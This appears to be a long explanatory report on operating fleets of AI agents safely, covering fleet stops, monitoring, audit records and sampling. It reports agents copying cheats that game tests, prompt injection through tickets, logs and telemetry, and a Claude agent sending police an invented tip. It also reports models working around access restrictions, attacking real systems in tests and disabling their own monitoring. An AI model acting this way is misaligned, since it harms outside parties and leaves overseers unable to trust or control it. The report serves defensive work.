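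Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated, so the spread depends a lot on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so this result doesn't show that Claude models are generally safer.

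Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents can also invent cheats themselves. tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained about them without prompting from people.

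Workers that can't see each other's results should mostly avoid copying each other's cheating. Agents in large teams almost never cheated when the record was empty (2 of 314). Cheating also didn't spread much through notes. Among fresh agents given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen an empty record. Starting each worker with an empty context window is therefore a fairly good defence.

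But isolation doesn't stop agents from cheating, since one sentence about acceptance raised the rate from 7% to 44% among agents working alone. A worker that knows its ticket will close when disk usage falls below 80% might change how usage is measured. Vaid tested only programming problems that agents couldn't solve honestly, so cheating rates would presumably be much lower on ordinary tickets. Many fleets also share information through old tickets, a code repository or a store of lessons, even if none of these is called a team record. Cutting these channels would also prevent workers from reusing each other's good solutions.

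### Errors passed from one agent to the next

An accidental error can spread when one agent's output is another's input, as in LaunchDarkly's three-agent chain for handling alerts. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors at the start of a chain of calculations and counted how many later stages they corrupted. An error that raised no alarm corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. This growth is largely built into the test, since each stage calculates with the number from the previous one. The test also used a single Claude agent for all the stages rather than several separate agents.

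When a tool failed openly, the agent did the calculation itself and always got the right final answer. It never got the right answer when an earlier value was plausible but wrong, and retrying reproduced the error. In a further test that allowed the agent to correct the fault, it recovered in 67% of cases when given a trusted copy of the earlier value and in 8% without one. An agent that receives a diagnosis from another agent should therefore have access to the original logs as well as the summary. Rereading the logs takes time and tokens, but otherwise a wrong diagnosis may carry through to the repair.

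Reports from developers also suggest that handing work between agents is a weak point. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined 944 resolved reports from 21 projects. Problems with coordinating and running agents made up 22.0%, and problems with memory and shared state 14.7%. In one case, parallel tasks repeated in a loop and the agent that should have combined their results never ran. In another, the system lost some agents' updates when it merged parallel results. The reports come from people building or using these tools, so they probably leave out many errors that nobody noticed.

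MAST, an older classification from 2025, reached a similar conclusion. According to Parakhin, it sorted 1,642 recorded runs into 14 kinds of failure and attributed 32.3% of failures to agents working at cross purposes. The tested systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but those rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### Stopping the whole fleet

A restart limit for each item can miss a fault that makes many items fail once each. If a supplier changes a service and 150 of 200 workers fail within ten minutes, each affected item has used only one of its attempts. The supervisor process also needs to count failures across the fleet and stop everything when too many occur together.

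The threshold is a compromise between stopping the fleet needlessly and missing a real fault. Suppose 2% of tasks normally fail and the fleet completes 5,000 tasks a day. If the supervisor process checks tasks in batches of 50 and stops the fleet when five or more in a batch fail, chance alone will trigger a stop about once every three days, or about once every three weeks if the threshold is six. If a shared fault raises the failure rate to 30%, either threshold will almost certainly stop the fleet within one batch.

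Workers that delete the wrong folder and report success won't trigger this stop, so the fleet also needs limits on actions, such as a maximum number of deletions per hour. AWS is adding a similar limit after its October outage, when faulty health checks made its automation take working machines out of service and engineers had to turn the automation off. A single load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, will be able to remove only a limited amount of capacity when checks fail, but the automation will respond more slowly when many machines really have failed.

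AWS also shut down the automation behind the DynamoDB fault worldwide until it could be fixed, although only one region had been affected. That was sensible because every region could have had the same fault, but it left AWS without automatic updates to those address records. A company that stops a patching fleet similarly leaves known flaws open for longer.

The stop mechanism has to work during an outage, unlike Symphony's, which depends on reaching the project board. At AWS, the failure also disabled some internal tools, which engineers had to repair before they could continue the recovery. Revoking the workers' credentials is a useful backup because it also stops workers the supervisor process no longer tracks.

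Killing every worker immediately can leave files half moved or servers half updated. It is usually safer to stop assigning work and block new changes, but let workers finish actions they have already started. Once the cause is fixed, the fleet should restart with a few workers and add the rest gradually, so that hundreds of delayed jobs don't overload the recovered service.

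## Hostile text in the data that agents read

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, but an outsider can also cause a failure on purpose. Prompt injection means placing text in data that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the owner's instructions, the ticket and the log output all end up in the same prompt, and models can't reliably separate the owner's instructions from the rest. An agent that follows an instruction in a support ticket uses its owner's credentials to do what the ticket's writer asked.

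### Who can write to the queue

Strangers write tickets, emails and bug reports, and they also write parts of the logs. A log of failed logins contains whatever username each visitor typed. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that an attacker can get text into a security log without breaking in, because the system is designed to record suspicious requests. A single request can carry both an attack and an instruction to ignore it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) identifies the names of stored files as another source, since whoever uploads a file can choose its name.

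Hostile text can come from legitimate companies as well as criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the cloud provider had been prompting AI agents to disclose local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as an anti-abuse measure and says it will stop.

An engineer who works through tickets alongside one agent may notice an odd passage. A fleet can read thousands of tickets that no person has seen, and that volume also gives an attacker more attempts. If each hostile ticket has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who files 100 of them has a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

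The attempts may not be independent, though, since a text that works on one worker may work on most of the others. A single copy may also reach many workers, because every worker investigating an outage might read the same log, and a shared store of lessons like Kiro's could spread the text to workers that never opened the log.

### Cline's triage agent

Cline makes a coding agent. In December 2025, it set up a second agent, running on Claude, to triage issues reported on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while analysing it.

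According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until Khan published the finding on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. When replacing the token for publishing new versions of its command-line program, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens.

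On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, but someone could have used the same token to distribute something much more harmful.

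The triage agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the program that published releases, which gave an attacker a route to the publishing credentials. Anyone who checked only the agent's permissions would have missed this. Cline now compares giving such an agent a shell to "giving every GitHub user shell access", and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only with no shell.

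### False evidence

Planted text doesn't have to look like a command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that investigate faults using telemetry, the logs and measurements a running system produces. Their simulated attacker had no account on the target system and no knowledge of the agent, but could plant a false explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy in the telemetry. The remedies included installing software from a malicious source and reverting to a version with a known flaw.

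The agents adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of 180 trials across three test applications. The more resistant of the two agent designs, running on GPT-4.1, still did so in 82.2% of its trials. Ten standard injection texts all failed, even in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of those runs. The models had apparently learned to distrust suspicious commands but not a plausible wrong diagnosis.

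A human reviewer may not catch this, because the agents often added true details from their own investigation, such as the exact version of the server software, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and models now vary widely in how well they resist instructions hidden in data. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools to investigate and fix problems. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, compared with none in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. The 19.4% figure is rough because Shah used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous.

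When Shah told the models only to report their findings, seven of the eight issued the planted command in under 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. Removing the tools that make changes would have prevented all of these commands.

An agent that can only read data can still be manipulated into writing a misleading report. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini, a small older model, summarize security logs that contained planted text, without giving it any tools. One kind of planted text distorted 96% of its summaries. The distorted summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Few called it harmless, so a program that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. Planted text also works in industrial paperwork. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65.1% of 3,000 injection attempts succeeded on tasks such as customs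 classification and procurement.

### Splitting the work

A worker is most dangerous when it reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can take actions, including sending messages outside the company. An attacker has no way to instruct a worker that reads no outside text. A worker without private data has little to leak, and one that can't act can only give a wrong answer. The structural defence is to divide these three abilities among different workers and programs, so that an attacker who controls one gains little.

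An agent investigating a failed checkout needs measurements, logs and runbooks. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running programs on clusters of machines, argues in *Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on OpenShift* that if one agent has access to all three, a hostile log entry can give an attacker all three sets of credentials. Red Hat adds that using three agents doesn't help if they share a container, because they still share its memory and network access.

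Red Hat therefore gives each agent its own sandbox and access to one system. The log agent can reach only the log store and a locally run model. When it finishes, a program deletes the sandbox. A lead agent in Anthropic's cloud receives only the three summaries, so customers' details in the raw logs should stay inside the company.

Red Hat says that a hijacked log agent could do no damage outside its own sandbox. Its credentials would not allow such damage, but the lead agent reads its summary and may be misled by it. In Red Hat's demonstration, the lead agent starts the other agents through a general command line. A tool that accepted only an agent's name and a task would limit what a misled lead agent could do.

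PatchPilot, a patching system for thousands of code repositories, instead keeps the credentials for uploading code and starting tests away from the agent, so a hijacked agent can't use them directly. *We Gave an Agent Production Code Access* (Johner, 2026) describes how an ordinary program scans for flaws, copies the affected code into a folder and starts an agent there. The agent only edits files. The program then checks for stray files, uploads the change, opens a pull request and starts the automated tests. If the tests fail, it gives the agent the logs and lets it try again, up to a limit. A person reviews and merges the result.

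The sandbox was harder to get right. The agent has to build containers to check its work, so the team gave it access to the host machine's Docker service, and that access was enough to let it escape the sandbox. The team has since moved to a design that puts the agent and a separate Docker service inside a small virtual machine, but Johner describes this design as still in its infancy.

Limits like these don't depend on the model resisting hostile text. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, tested three open models on failure reports that contained a note planted by a customer. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, but the limits around the agent still worked.

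### One ticket through such a design

Suppose a customer reports that checkout fails, and the ticket also contains a passage meant to make an agent install an insecure version of the payment software. The design below combines Red Hat's separate sandboxes with PatchPilot's separate program.

| Step | What it reads | What it can do | What an attacker could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket worker | The ticket | Choose a service, a type of fault and an urgency from fixed lists | A wrong label |
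| Measurements worker | Error rates and response times | Report numbers for that service | Misleading numbers, since outsiders can cause errors |
| Log worker | Logs with users' text removed | Report error codes, counts and times | Little, unless the removal missed a field |
| Diagnosis worker | The other workers' answers | Choose "undo the last release", "restart" or "ask a person" | A wrong choice |
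| Ordinary program | The diagnosis worker's choice | Check it against fixed rules, then carry it out after approval | A wrong action that passes the rules and the engineer |

The following example of this process takes its figures from Red Hat's demonstration, which used simulated data. The ticket worker labels the ticket "checkout, payment failure, urgent". The measurements worker reports that 12.4% of requests are failing. The log worker finds 3,400 errors since 14:31 and a new release at 14:28. The diagnosis worker chooses to undo the release. The program confirms that the errors began after the release and requests approval from the engineer on call, who sees the numbers and approves. The program then uses its own credential to restore the previous version.

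The planted passage reaches only the ticket worker. It can't get the insecure software installed, because no later step accepts the name of a program to install, but it might still get the ticket labelled "not urgent". Limiting the model to fixed choices doesn't prevent this, since an attacker can still influence which one it picks. With fixed choices, Pandey and Bhujang's attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, down from 26.6% with no defences. The program should therefore compare the label with the measurements and send a "not urgent" ticket about a failing service to a person.

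A defence from Pasquini and colleagues protects the log worker by finding the parts of the telemetry that outsiders can write and masking them before the agent reads it. It blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at diagnosing faults, since what users typed rarely helps to explain an outage. In a ticket, however, the customer's words are the evidence. If checkout fails only for people paying with a gift card, the fixed lists may have no entry for that detail, and someone will have to read the ticket.

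### Filters and newer models

A company can also use a filter to catch hostile text before its agents read it. Shah tested several filters on 32 hostile texts planted in logs. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. The ordinary-looking entries around the texts seem to have disguised them.

Safeguards built for a particular agent do better. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At 0.5%, the attacker with 100 tickets still has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

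Newer models resist prompt injection even better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external test of this kind.

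These results don't show that a fleet is safe. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for whatever the test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, so the company trained a model to find new attacks. Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help, though. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, covers research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may also mostly repeat one attack. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

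### Workers that must read and act

A patching agent's work is hard to split because the agent has to read other people's code and release notes, then write code of its own, which can't be limited to a fixed list of choices. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends that tickets, runbooks and similar material never directly authorise a privileged action. PatchPilot follows that rule, but a hijacked agent could still hide a harmful change in its pull request. One of PatchPilot's pull requests changed about 70,000 lines after a few routine updates, far more than a reviewer is likely to read closely. The automated tests also run whatever the agent wrote, so the machines that run them shouldn't have access to release credentials either.

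Johner's team tells the agent which folders to distrust and tests it on repositories with planted text, but expects some attacks to be new to the agent. The remaining option is to limit how much an attacker gains from each successful attack. For example, if a fleet of agents reads customers' complaints and issues refunds, the payment program could cap refunds at $50 per ticket and $1,000 a day for the whole fleet. An attacker who found a text that always worked could still take $1,000 a day until someone noticed.

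## Monitoring a fleet at work

How soon someone notices a problem depends on what the company monitors. A worker that pays a refund because of a planted instruction keeps running normally and does something its job allows, so only a check of the refund itself would reveal the problem. The company therefore has to check three separate things about each worker: whether it is running normally, whether its job allows what it does, and whether each action was right.

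| Question | How to answer it | A failure this catches | A failure this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the worker running? | Watch heartbeats, error counts, queue length and cost | A worker that hangs during a disk scan | The PocketOS agent, which deleted the database without crashing |
| Is it staying within its task? | Compare each action with the systems and credentials assigned to the worker | The PocketOS agent, which used a token from an unrelated file | A worker that labels a report of a break-in "low priority" |
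| Is its result right? | Compare the result with other evidence | The mislabelled break-in, if someone rereads the ticket | A worker that clears the right disk with another team's credential |

Ordinary dashboards don't measure whether the agents' answers are correct. They count a wrong answer delivered on time as a finished item, so a fleet that mislabels every ticket can still show a short queue, no errors and low costs.

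Dashboards could mislead people even before there were agents. An engineer writing for CNCF describes a 2 a.m. outage call with eight suppliers, each looking at a green dashboard. The cause was in a subcontractor's network data, which nobody had connected to the monitoring. The engineer expects agents to have similar trouble when their information is scattered, and to make plausible errors that reviewers miss.

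The model can also get worse while the service keeps running. Willison (2025) noted a bug that lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers for almost a month. A fleet using that model could have kept finishing items at its usual rate.

### A record of every action

When someone finds a mistake, the team needs a record of each action to find out what happened and which other items the mistake affected. The program that runs the tool calls should write this record. The table shows an example where a worker clearing a full disk deletes the wrong folder.

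| What to record | In this example | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The input the agent saw | The alert and the list of folders | Whether the list was wrong or the agent misread it |
| Instructions and exact model version | Version 12 of the runbook, and the model's full version number | Which other workers had the same instructions and model |
| The tool call | The deletion command with the folder's full path | What the worker actually tried to delete |
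| The returned value | The command's output, including any error | Whether the command worked |
| The credential used | An identifier for the token, but not the token itself | Whether the worker used only its own access |
| The outcome | Free disk space and missing files, measured by another program | Whether the alert is resolved and what the fix damaged |

The CNCF post calls such a record a decision trace and recommends that it also include the policies in force at the time and the explanations the agent considered and rejected. Without a trace, a team may be unable to reproduce a decision because someone changed the prompt on Tuesday, the model changed on Thursday, and nobody kept the input.

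*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) bases its recommendations on what an investigator would need after an agent causes harm. It recommends logging every component around the model, including filters, because the fault may lie there. It also recommends recording how the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after use. In the PocketOS case, an investigator would need to know that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file, because knowing only that the token was valid wouldn't explain much.

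They divide an agent's errors into four kinds: observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The worker that deleted the wrong folder may have overlooked a line in the list, misunderstood what the folder was for, chosen to delete it when it should have asked, or typed the wrong path. Each error needs a different fix, and a supervisor who sees only the deletion command can't tell which one occurred.

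One example from practice is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described the flaw but left out the prompts and outputs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway.

An agent's own summary can't replace these records, because the model that made the mistake also writes the summary. In Li's experiment with lost replies, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicated action. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. The list of rejected explanations called for in the CNCF post is therefore a useful lead for an investigator, but weak evidence of why the agent acted.

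With a complete record, the team can also rerun the decision using simulated tools. If the agent deletes the folder in 19 of 20 reruns, the instructions or the folder list probably caused the mistake, and other workers may well have made it too. If it deletes the folder only once, the error is rare. Reruns need the same model version and settings, so they may become impossible once the vendor withdraws the model.

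Storing every prompt in full would waste a lot of space, because each one repeats the conversation so far. The program can store each new piece of the conversation once, in order, and rebuild any prompt from the pieces. It also has to record each compaction, since the agent then works from the shortened version.

### Checking a sample

Records help to explain a mistake that someone has already found. To find mistakes in the first place, a team can have people re-examine a random sample of finished items, such as dismissed alerts. If a share *p* of the items are wrong, and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is:

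1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the team needs 299 checks if the error rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. A reviewer who misses some errors needs more checks.

| Error rate | Checks if the reviewer catches every error | If the reviewer catches 80% | If the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

The share of dismissed alerts that are real attacks can be far lower than the share of attacks the agent misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, the agent missed 5% of the 50 real ones. That is an average of 2.5 wrong dismissals among more than 9,750, or about 0.026%. To have a 95% chance of finding one wrong dismissal, the team would need to check nearly 11,700 dismissed alerts, more than the agent dismisses in a day. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take about 2,900 hours.

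Suppose the team checks 100 dismissals a day instead. If a model update makes the agent miss half of all attacks, the team will need about 12 days to have a 95% chance of checking at least one missed attack. By then the agent will have missed about 300.

The team can improve the odds of finding errors by choosing part of the sample deliberately. Tsegai and colleagues found that one design dismissed nearly all attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, so dismissals based on empty searches deserve extra checks. The team should calculate the error rate for those dismissals separately and check a smaller random sample of everything else to catch errors it didn't expect.

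A few checks every day are better than the same total done once a month, because a fleet's errors tend to come in clusters. If all 500 workers delete the wrong folder on the same night, a single check the next morning will find the problem. A team that does all its checks on the first Monday of the month could miss it for weeks.

### Planted cases, later events and sudden changes

Supervisors can measure missed attacks with much less work by planting cases with known answers than by reviewing randomly chosen dismissals. If an agent misses 5% of attacks, 59 planted attacks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Getting the same chance from random dismissals would mean reviewing nearly 11,700 of them.

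Planted cases can also reveal a sudden decline. Suppose the team plants five attacks a day and investigates if the agent misses two or more. An agent that normally misses 5% of planted attacks would trigger an investigation on about 2% of days. If it started missing half, there would be an 81% chance of triggering an investigation on the first day.

Monitoring agents with planted attacks is limited because the team can only plant attacks it has thought of. The planted cases must also look ordinary to the agent, so the supervisor process has to keep a private list of them. Without that list, a later worker might lock a real employee's account because of a fake attack.

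Later events can also expose mistakes, including kinds that nobody thought to plant as tests. A cleared disk may fill up again, a customer may reopen a ticket, or a break-in may turn out to have begun with a dismissed alert. The team has to link each event to the earlier item to use it as evidence. A disk may take hours to fill up again, but an intruder can go unnoticed for months, and some mistakes never lead to a visible event. The number of reopened tickets may also be low because customers have given up.

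Sudden changes in volume are the easiest sign to watch for. The agent in the example passes on about 246 alerts a day. If the queue had the same mix every day, chance would rarely move that number by more than 28. An agent that stopped recognising attacks would pass on about 199, which would stand out. One that missed half of them would pass on about 224, which would stand out in a weekly average but not on a single day. Real queues vary more, so small declines would be harder to see.

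A jump in deletions, faster dismissals or more empty searches would also be worth investigating, though none of them proves that something is wrong. For example, agents may process ten thousand alerts in half the usual time because they have a better runbook.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's agents sent police in Philadelphia an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police site that collects tips.

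Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

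CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police hadn't known about it until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The agent was running, and a program that only enforced its written instructions might well have allowed it to submit the form. A better check would have tested whether the action could affect anyone outside the test. The spam marking on the police's side probably limited the harm, but Anthropic had no control over it.

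Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases the company had identified had "minimal real-world impact". In some of them, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Because a shortened link hides its destination, logs should record both the address an agent requested and the address it reached.

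Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Cutting access first is sensible because training can't rule out a bad action. A company whose fleet patches live servers can't disconnect the agents and still get the work done, but it can remove their permission to make one kind of change.

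### Detecting mistakes in time

Anthropic was also slow to find incidents in its cybersecurity exercises. The earliest, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, rather than an alert from Anthropic's own systems.

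The exercises were supposed to have no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Before each run, an ordinary program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeded.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scale of the later search. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company's website in four runs. If the runs happened one after another, an alarm during the first might have prevented the other three.

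The search depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 the company stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar approach, with longer storage for riskier work. An operator who deleted a fleet's records after 30 days would have none left from the time of a mistake discovered 81 days later. But longer storage also puts customers' privacy at risk, because the records may contain their private details.

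Anthropic now has a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate automated monitors read the transcripts afterwards. They found that models had used several faults in the sandboxes' set-up, though this had not compromised any outside systems.

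How soon someone has to check an agent's action depends on how long the action can be undone. Someone has to check deletions before the grace period ends, but a weekly sample may be enough for labels on routine tickets. A message to the police can't be taken back once someone has read it, so the check has to come before the agent sends it.

Agents sometimes give a warning themselves. Anthropic's assessment of the security exercises reports that in some cases the models tried to stop the task. A supervisor process should treat this as a reason to call a person. Symphony starts another session whenever a task is still open, so it might instead send a new worker to continue.

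### Alarms outside the workers' reach

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Workers should therefore have no credential that can change an alarm, its threshold or the list of people it notifies. This rules out an arrangement like Ramp's, where agents delete monitors they find noisy.

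The program around the agent can also send each action record to a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't let workers edit or delete old ones. Otherwise, a worker clearing a full disk might accidentally delete its own history.

An alarm can also fail silently. To catch this, a program outside the fleet can trigger a harmless test alarm every day and check that it reaches the person on call. The monitoring system should also send its own heartbeat to a service on separate servers and a separate network. Otherwise one outage can stop both the workers and the alarm.

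A model that checks an agent's work may share that agent's blind spots. Measuring the outcome directly, for example by checking free disk space, avoids much of this problem because the result doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. The measurement should come from a program that the agent can't change.

### When an alarm goes off

An alarm has to reach someone who can act on it, at any hour. If a fleet has deleted the wrong folders, the alarm should go to the engineer responsible for the servers, who knows what the folders held, and to the person who runs the fleet, who knows how to stop it. In a small company they may be the same person. Security staff should also be called if a worker agent has used somebody else's credential or followed a planted instruction, because an attacker may still be active. If the action affected another organisation, someone has to notify it, preferably before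 the investigation is complete.

People woken for every alarm would soon start ignoring them. Claude Code's classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 tool calls a night would raise about 40 false alarms. A deletion outside the task is worth waking someone for, but most labelling errors can wait until morning.

If nobody responds within, say, ten minutes, the supervisor process should block changes automatically. Waiting often costs little. With the figures from the earlier patching example, an eight-hour pause costs an average of $160 for an ordinary flaw and $4,000 for one under active attack. In the second case, a person may have to patch by hand or switch off the affected feature.

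The order of the response affects how much the team can save:

1. Block the kind of action that went wrong, such as deletion, for every worker. Do this by removing the permission, because a worker may ignore or never receive a new instruction.
2. Stop assigning new items, and extend the pause to the whole fleet if the cause may be shared. Workers that only read can often continue, unless they may be reading hostile text.
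3. Stop the timers that make damage permanent. A 48-hour grace period keeps running during an investigation, and a routine clean-up may replace the last good backup.
4. Keep the evidence. In Red Hat's design, a program deletes each agent's sandbox when the agent finishes, so someone would have to suspend that deletion too.
5. Search the action records for other items with the same model version, instructions and tool call.

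The work in progress still has to be left in a safe state. Suppose the alarm stops 200 workers while they are installing a patch on 200 servers. According to the action records, 50 haven't changed anything, 30 are partway through and 120 have finished.

The 50 untouched servers can wait, but the 30 partly patched ones need attention first because they may fail at the next restart. An engineer can take them out of service, then restore the old version if the patch caused the alarm or complete the installation if it didn't. The 120 finished servers may all have the same fault, so the engineer should test several of them before leaving them in use.

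A server's task should stay claimed until someone has decided what to do with the server, so that no other worker starts on it. Symphony holds its claims in memory and would lose them if restarted, so the team would also have to mark those tasks as paused on the project board.
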